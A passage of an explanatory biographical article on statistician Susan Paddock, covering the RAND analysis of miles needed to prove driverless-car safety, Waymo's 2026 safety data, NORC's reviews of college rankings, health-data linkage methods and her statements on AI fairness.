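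They also consider software updates, using the example of an old version that has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further testing if the engineers are certain that it is no worse, another 19 million miles if they are 99 percent sure, and about 170 million if they are 80 percent sure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and counts miles as evidence for a reliability claim only if the cars drove them with the same version of the software. Kalra and Paddock's formulas also assume a fleet that doesn't change.

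People were still discussing the paper in December 2025, when Bruce Schneier's security newsletter pointed readers to it, prompting a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). One of Zhao's co-authors said there that starting from prior evidence is more realistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence in it. But he also defended calculations that assume nothing changes, arguing that if a company has too little evidence even under those ideal conditions, its safety claim is clearly too optimistic.

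### Recommendations and an objection

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other kinds of evidence as well. They suggested simulations, tests of specific scenarios, mathematical modeling and accelerated testing. They also recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share the liability. Since some uncertainty would remain, they wanted regulators to plan from the start to collect data, review it on a schedule and change the safety requirements accordingly.

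Paddock called the 1.3 million miles "important data", GlobalSpec reported, but said they were far too few to calculate safety rates. Even after 10 million miles, she said, "one still would not be able to draw statistical conclusions about safety and reliability", according to Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*.

Paddock was right about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.1 in 10 million miles. Her statement is too broad for injuries. An exact Poisson calculation shows that about 8 million miles would probably be enough to detect an improvement if a fleet injured 80 percent fewer people than human drivers do. The true number is somewhat higher because one crash can injure several people. Her statement holds for the 20 percent improvement in the report's main example.

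Brad Templeton, who blogs about self-driving cars, objected to the report's standard of proof. In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, he argues that the goal should be to show that a car is unlikely to be much worse than a human driver, not to prove that it is better. Society licenses new drivers after a short test and takes the license away if they drive badly, though no teenager could pass a test like RAND's. Templeton would have companies use test tracks, simulations and supervised driving first, then let customers ride while the company tracks the accident rate closely. If the rate looked too high, the company would restrict where the cars drive or put safety drivers back in.

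He acknowledges that Kalra and Paddock never said testing was impossible, and blames commentators and the press for that reading. They also mention the kind of test he wants, called a non-inferiority test. It requires fewer miles, but still many when the test measures deaths. Ruling out a death rate twice that of human drivers takes 137 million miles without a death. Showing that a fleet is no more than 20 percent worse than human drivers takes about 3.6 billion miles if the fleet is really 20 percent safer.

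The comparison with teenagers also has a weakness. Regulators can let a new driver on the road because they have decades of data on other new drivers, but had nothing similar for autonomous cars in 2016. Still, Templeton's plan for a cautious launch with close monitoring is quite similar to the pilot studies and adaptive regulation that Kalra and Paddock recommended. The two approaches differ mainly in whether to presume the cars are safe while the data come in.

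### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from more than 220 million at the end of March. In late October, Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the company had passed 300 million autonomous miles. According to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla's robotaxis passed 10 million miles in December. Paddock had called that number too few. Tesla did not make clear whether its total includes miles with a human supervisor.

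Waymo has therefore driven more than 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if nobody dies. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after another car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The human benchmark includes every road death, whoever is at fault, so a consistent count would include this one and raise the requirement to at least 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

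The evidence on injuries is much stronger. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Over the 271.3 million miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury (about 180, compared with an expected 1,020) and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or a death (about 3, compared with an expected 58).

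These totals exceed the 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million miles for crashes that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo needed far fewer miles than that because its measured improvement is about four times the 20 percent they assumed. But its benchmarks differ from theirs. Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

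Empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the difference in injury rates. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. This could make the injury rate look better, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82 percent lower.

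Changes to the software are a more serious problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says these changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo combines data from all its software versions because analyzing each version separately would reduce statistical power. It does evaluate each new version separately before release.

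Good results on surface streets are also weak evidence of safety on freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

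Waymo may be able to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers sooner than it could reach the report's largest mileage estimates. At about 50 million miles a quarter, it would need 55 years to reach 11 billion miles. But if its cars cause 80 percent fewer deaths, it would need only about 578 million miles for an 80 percent chance of showing that they are safer, and could reach that total by early 2028.

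## Leadership at NORC and public statements on AI

NORC, originally the National Opinion Research Center, is an independent nonprofit affiliated with the University of Chicago. It does surveys and other research for governments, companies and nonprofits. In April 2019 NORC announced that Paddock would succeed Kirk Wolter as executive vice president and chief statistician. In that job she led the statistics and methodology team and sat on the executive council.

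She was still chief statistician in June 2023 but had become chief scientist by August 2024. According to her NORC profile as of June 2026, she was responsible for the organization's design and analysis methods and led a division of statisticians, data scientists, methodologists and AI experts. She has also advised on the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and AP VoteCast, a survey of voters in US elections.

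### Reviews of college rankings

In January 2024 NORC began a study of college rankings with funding from Vanderbilt University, according to NORC's *College Ranking Systems Assessment*. *College Ranking Systems* (Barari, Newsom and colleagues, 2024) examined the rankings published by *U.S. News & World Report*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Forbes*, Times Higher Education and QS. *International College Ranking Systems* (Barari, Park and Paddock, 2025) examined Times Higher Education and QS again and added the Academic Ranking of World Universities, known as the Shanghai ranking. Paddock is the last author of both reports, and her NORC colleague Soubhik Barari is the first.

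Vanderbilt appears in these rankings, so it has a stake in how people see them. But the 2025 review relies largely on the providers' own descriptions of their methods, which readers can check.

Both reviews examine whether the rankings have construct validity, meaning that a number measures what its makers intend it to. A provider first has to define a quality, then choose a measurement that represents it, and finally set exact procedures for turning data into a score. For teaching quality, it would need to decide what good teaching includes, what evidence would show it and how to score that evidence.

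The reviewers concluded that none of the providers takes the first step of clearly defining what its ranking measures. "Many aspects of college rankings suffer from a lack of construct validity," Paddock told NORC's newsletter in October 2024.

The international rankings focus on research and reputation, which are easier to get data on than teaching. The Shanghai ranking uses Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals to judge the quality of education and faculty. QS uses the ratio of faculty to students, which Barari and colleagues say is only weakly related to learning and student satisfaction. They also cite a ten-year project in which Corbin Campbell's team observed 732 instructors at nine American institutions. Rigorous and active teaching was more common at regional state universities than at flagship or private research universities, which usually rank higher. Nine American institutions are too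 few to generalize from worldwide, but the result is a good reason not to treat research prestige as a measure of teaching.

A valid ranking should also predict outcomes such as graduates' earnings, and it should work equally well for different kinds of institutions. Both are hard to check across borders because countries define employment and graduate success differently, and some collect much better data than others. British universities, for example, must report standardized figures to a national agency. This could help them in the rankings because their data are available, or hurt them because the data reveal more.

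Another test is reliability, which here means that repeating the procedure gives the same result. In 2007 Răzvan Florian could not reproduce the Shanghai ranking from its raw data. Domingo Docampo argued in 2013 that the ranking was reproducible, but that its published description was too ambiguous for others to follow exactly.

A university's position can also change even if the university doesn't. In the Shanghai ranking, the top university on each measure gets 100 points and the others are scored in proportion. If the leader's raw score rises from 80 to 100, a university whose raw score stays at 40 falls from 50 points to 40.

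Changes in which universities are eligible have a similar effect. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of universities in the QS ranking from Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa rose from 37 to 46 percent. Within the top 500, their average position improved by 48 places. It is hard to tell how much of that came from universities improving and how much from changes in which ones were included.

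The weights also affect the ranking. Suppose college A scores 90 for reputation and 70 for everything else, while college B scores 75 and 80. A wins by 79 to 77.75 if reputation counts for 45 percent, as it does at QS, but B wins by 78.25 to 77 if it counts for 35 percent. QS says that students' priorities determine its weights, but the reviewers found little explanation of how it turns survey answers into percentages.

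### Reputation, citations and uncertainty

Reputation surveys let providers ask about qualities that other data miss, but universities can influence the results. QS asks each institution for 400 names a year for its survey list, so a university can nominate collaborators who are likely to praise it. QS does not let respondents vote for their own institution, but two universities can still favor each other. Times Higher Education itself chooses whom to invite.

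Respondents in different countries may also use the same scale differently. To correct for this, Barari and colleagues suggest anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates the same fictional university. If one person gives it 8 out of 10 and another gives it 6, the second is probably a harsher judge. The second person's 7 for a real university would then reflect a higher opinion than the first person's 7.

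Citation counts also need to be adjusted for field, as QS and Times Higher Education do, because papers in medicine typically get far more citations than papers in the humanities. One of the Times measures also uses the 75th percentile of a university's citation scores, which limits the influence of a few famous papers. If the most-cited of 100 papers gets 5,000 more citations, the average rises by 50 but the 75th percentile stays the same.

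None of the major providers publishes confidence intervals for all its ranks. Suppose two colleges score 81 and 80, and each score has a standard error of 2. If the errors are independent, the 1-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8. Without other information, there is only about a 64 percent chance that the first college is better, but the ranking puts them one place apart, just as it would if their scores differed by 10 points.

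The reviewers recommend that providers state each ranking's purpose, let readers choose their own weights and show which differences are meaningful. Barari and colleagues also suggest replacing ranks with tiers or ratings if the uncertainty is too great. Tiers would remove some false precision, but colleges near a boundary could still be put in the wrong tier by chance. Paddock and Adams had similarly found that some two-tier systems for doctors misplaced as many as a quarter of them.

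### Combining data for health policy

Paddock's recent papers also deal with using data collected for another purpose. In 2019, for example, only 1.6 percent of traditional Medicare claims included a code for social conditions that affect health, such as access to food, but a much higher share of people in a national survey of Medicare beneficiaries reported such conditions. Using only the claims would badly underestimate the problem.

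In *Statistical Data Integration for Health Policy Evidence-Building* (2025), Paddock, Franco and colleagues argue that combining data sources can be better than using any one alone. They say analysts should first assess the quality of each source for the question at hand, and ideally anchor the combined data to a source that represents the whole population.

One of their examples comes from Canada early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The national statistics agency quickly collected opinions about health authorities through a web survey, but anyone could choose to answer it. The agency's labor survey used a random sample but had no questions about trust. Two researchers combined the two surveys to estimate how much the whole population trusted health authorities.

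A simple form of this method is reweighting. Suppose young people make up half of the web respondents but a quarter of the population, and that 40 percent of the young respondents trust the authorities, compared with 60 percent of the older ones. The web survey gives an average of 50 percent. Weighting each group by its share of the population raises the estimate to 55 percent. The estimate is still wrong if the volunteers are more or less trusting than others of the same age.

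Analysts can also link records that belong to the same person. Without a shared identification number, they often use a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter proposed in 1969. For each pair of records, the analyst calculates

weight = ln(m/u)

where m is the probability of the observed pattern of agreement if the records belong to the same person, and u is its probability if they don't. Suppose dates of birth agree for 95 percent of true matches and for one in 20,000 other pairs. Agreement then has a weight of ln(0.95/0.00005), or 9.9. If sex agrees for 98 percent of true matches and half of other pairs, agreement adds only 0.7, while disagreement subtracts 3.2. The method assumes that the fields are independent within each group, so the analyst can add the weights. Pairs above a high threshold count as matches, pairs below a low one do not, and people often review those in between.

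One project linked 5.6 million hospital survey records with 84.6 million Medicare enrollment records, which could form about 474 trillion pairs. Analysts reduce this number by "blocking", which means comparing only records that agree on something such as year of birth. If there were 80 equally common birth years, about 6 trillion pairs would remain. But a patient with the wrong birth year in one file would never be matched correctly.

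When the files cover different people, analysts can use statistical matching instead. For example, one survey might record age and smoking, and another age and income. To study smoking and income together, an analyst might assume that the two are unrelated among people of the same age. If poorer people of a given age smoke more, the combined file won't show this. Paddock and colleagues warn that analysts can't test such assumptions with the data, so they should check how much their conclusions depend on them.

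They give a similar warning about shrinkage, which Paddock had used to rate hospitals. If most of the data come from a majority group, a model can pull estimates for minority groups toward the majority's results and hide a real disparity. Linking data also makes it easier to identify individuals. Adding random noise protects their privacy but can make the data less useful, especially for small groups.

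### Causal inference with official statistics

Paddock's other 2025 paper, "Challenges and Opportunities for Analytic and Causal Inference with Official Statistics", appeared in September in the *Journal of Official Statistics*. *The Survey Statistician* (2026) lists it in the fortieth-anniversary issue, with F. Jay Breidt and Robert Ashmead as her co-authors.

Government statistics mainly describe a population, for example by counting the hospital patients with a given diagnosis in one year. Analytic inference is about the process behind the numbers, such as how a diagnosis affects the expected length of a stay. Paddock and Breidt explain how the two are connected in their paper on combining data. A properly weighted survey estimates what analysts would calculate from data on the whole population, and that calculation estimates the underlying process. The error in the first step shrinks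 with the square root of the sample size, and the error in the second with the square root of the population size. For a sample of 1,000 from a population of a million, the first error is roughly 30 times as large, so the second hardly matters.

Causal inference is harder because it requires estimating what would have happened under a different policy, which no survey can observe. Their health policy paper describes an attempt to estimate how a health insurance lottery in Oregon affected long-term mortality. Researchers combined data from the experiment with a national study that had followed people for longer. They assumed that insurance affects later deaths only through outcomes the experiment had measured, so the estimate will be wrong if insurance also helps in some other way.

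### Professional offices

Paddock has chaired the health policy statistics and Bayesian statistics sections of the American Statistical Association, the main professional body for statisticians in the United States. She was then elected chair-elect of the board that coordinates all the sections, for a one-year term starting in January 2022, according to NORC's *Susan Paddock Announced as 2022 Chair-Elect of American Statistical Association* (2021).

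In her statement for that election, Paddock said she wanted the association to help sections coordinate their work on diversity and inclusion. Both sections she chaired had contributed to a mentoring program, but she acknowledged they were lucky to have money available when the request came. She also mentioned serving on two committees of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, without naming them.

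ASA members later elected her vice president for a term from 2024 to 2026. She was an associate editor of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* from 2009 to 2011, and NORC lists her as an editor of the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

### Statements on AI

When NORC announced Paddock's election as vice president of the association in June 2023, it listed "advancing statistical leadership in data science and AI" among her top priorities. The others were the association's work on diversity and accessibility, and speaking up for sound statistical practice in society. At NORC, she is an executive sponsor of initiatives on AI, research quality, and data protection.

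In *How NORC Is Using AI to Enhance the Research Process* (2025), Paddock's colleague Ting Yan reports that in preliminary tests, language models gave feedback on questionnaires similar to that of human reviewers. In another experiment, a chatbot asked follow-up questions and got more specific answers. NORC has also built tools to detect survey answers written by AI. The article does not quote Paddock.

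Paddock discussed AI in an August 2024 interview with Vince Welch of NORC's Center on Equity Research. According to the summary in NORC's *Susan Paddock on AI & Equity* (2024), she covered three sources of bias: the data, the algorithm's design and the way people present its results. Her paper on combining data has an example of biased data. Medicare records can underrepresent illness in minority groups because doctors diagnose it less often. An algorithm trained on those records could therefore underestimate how much care these patients need.

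She also described fairness as depending on context and requiring input from the people the technology affects. To see why context matters, suppose a hospital uses an algorithm to offer extra help to patients who are likely to be readmitted, and the true readmission rates are 20 percent in one group and 10 percent in another. A perfect algorithm would select 20 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. If the hospital instead selected 15 percent of each, it would miss a quarter of the patients in the first group who need help and select some in the second who don't. Equal selection rates would be a poor rule here, but they might make more sense if the recorded rates were biased.

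Paddock was optimistic about AI's potential to advance equity and said its developers should put people at the center. She also described using language processing to summarize text and understand a wider range of voices. The interview summary and her ASA priorities do not address AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or catastrophic risks from AI, so they are not evidence of her views on either.
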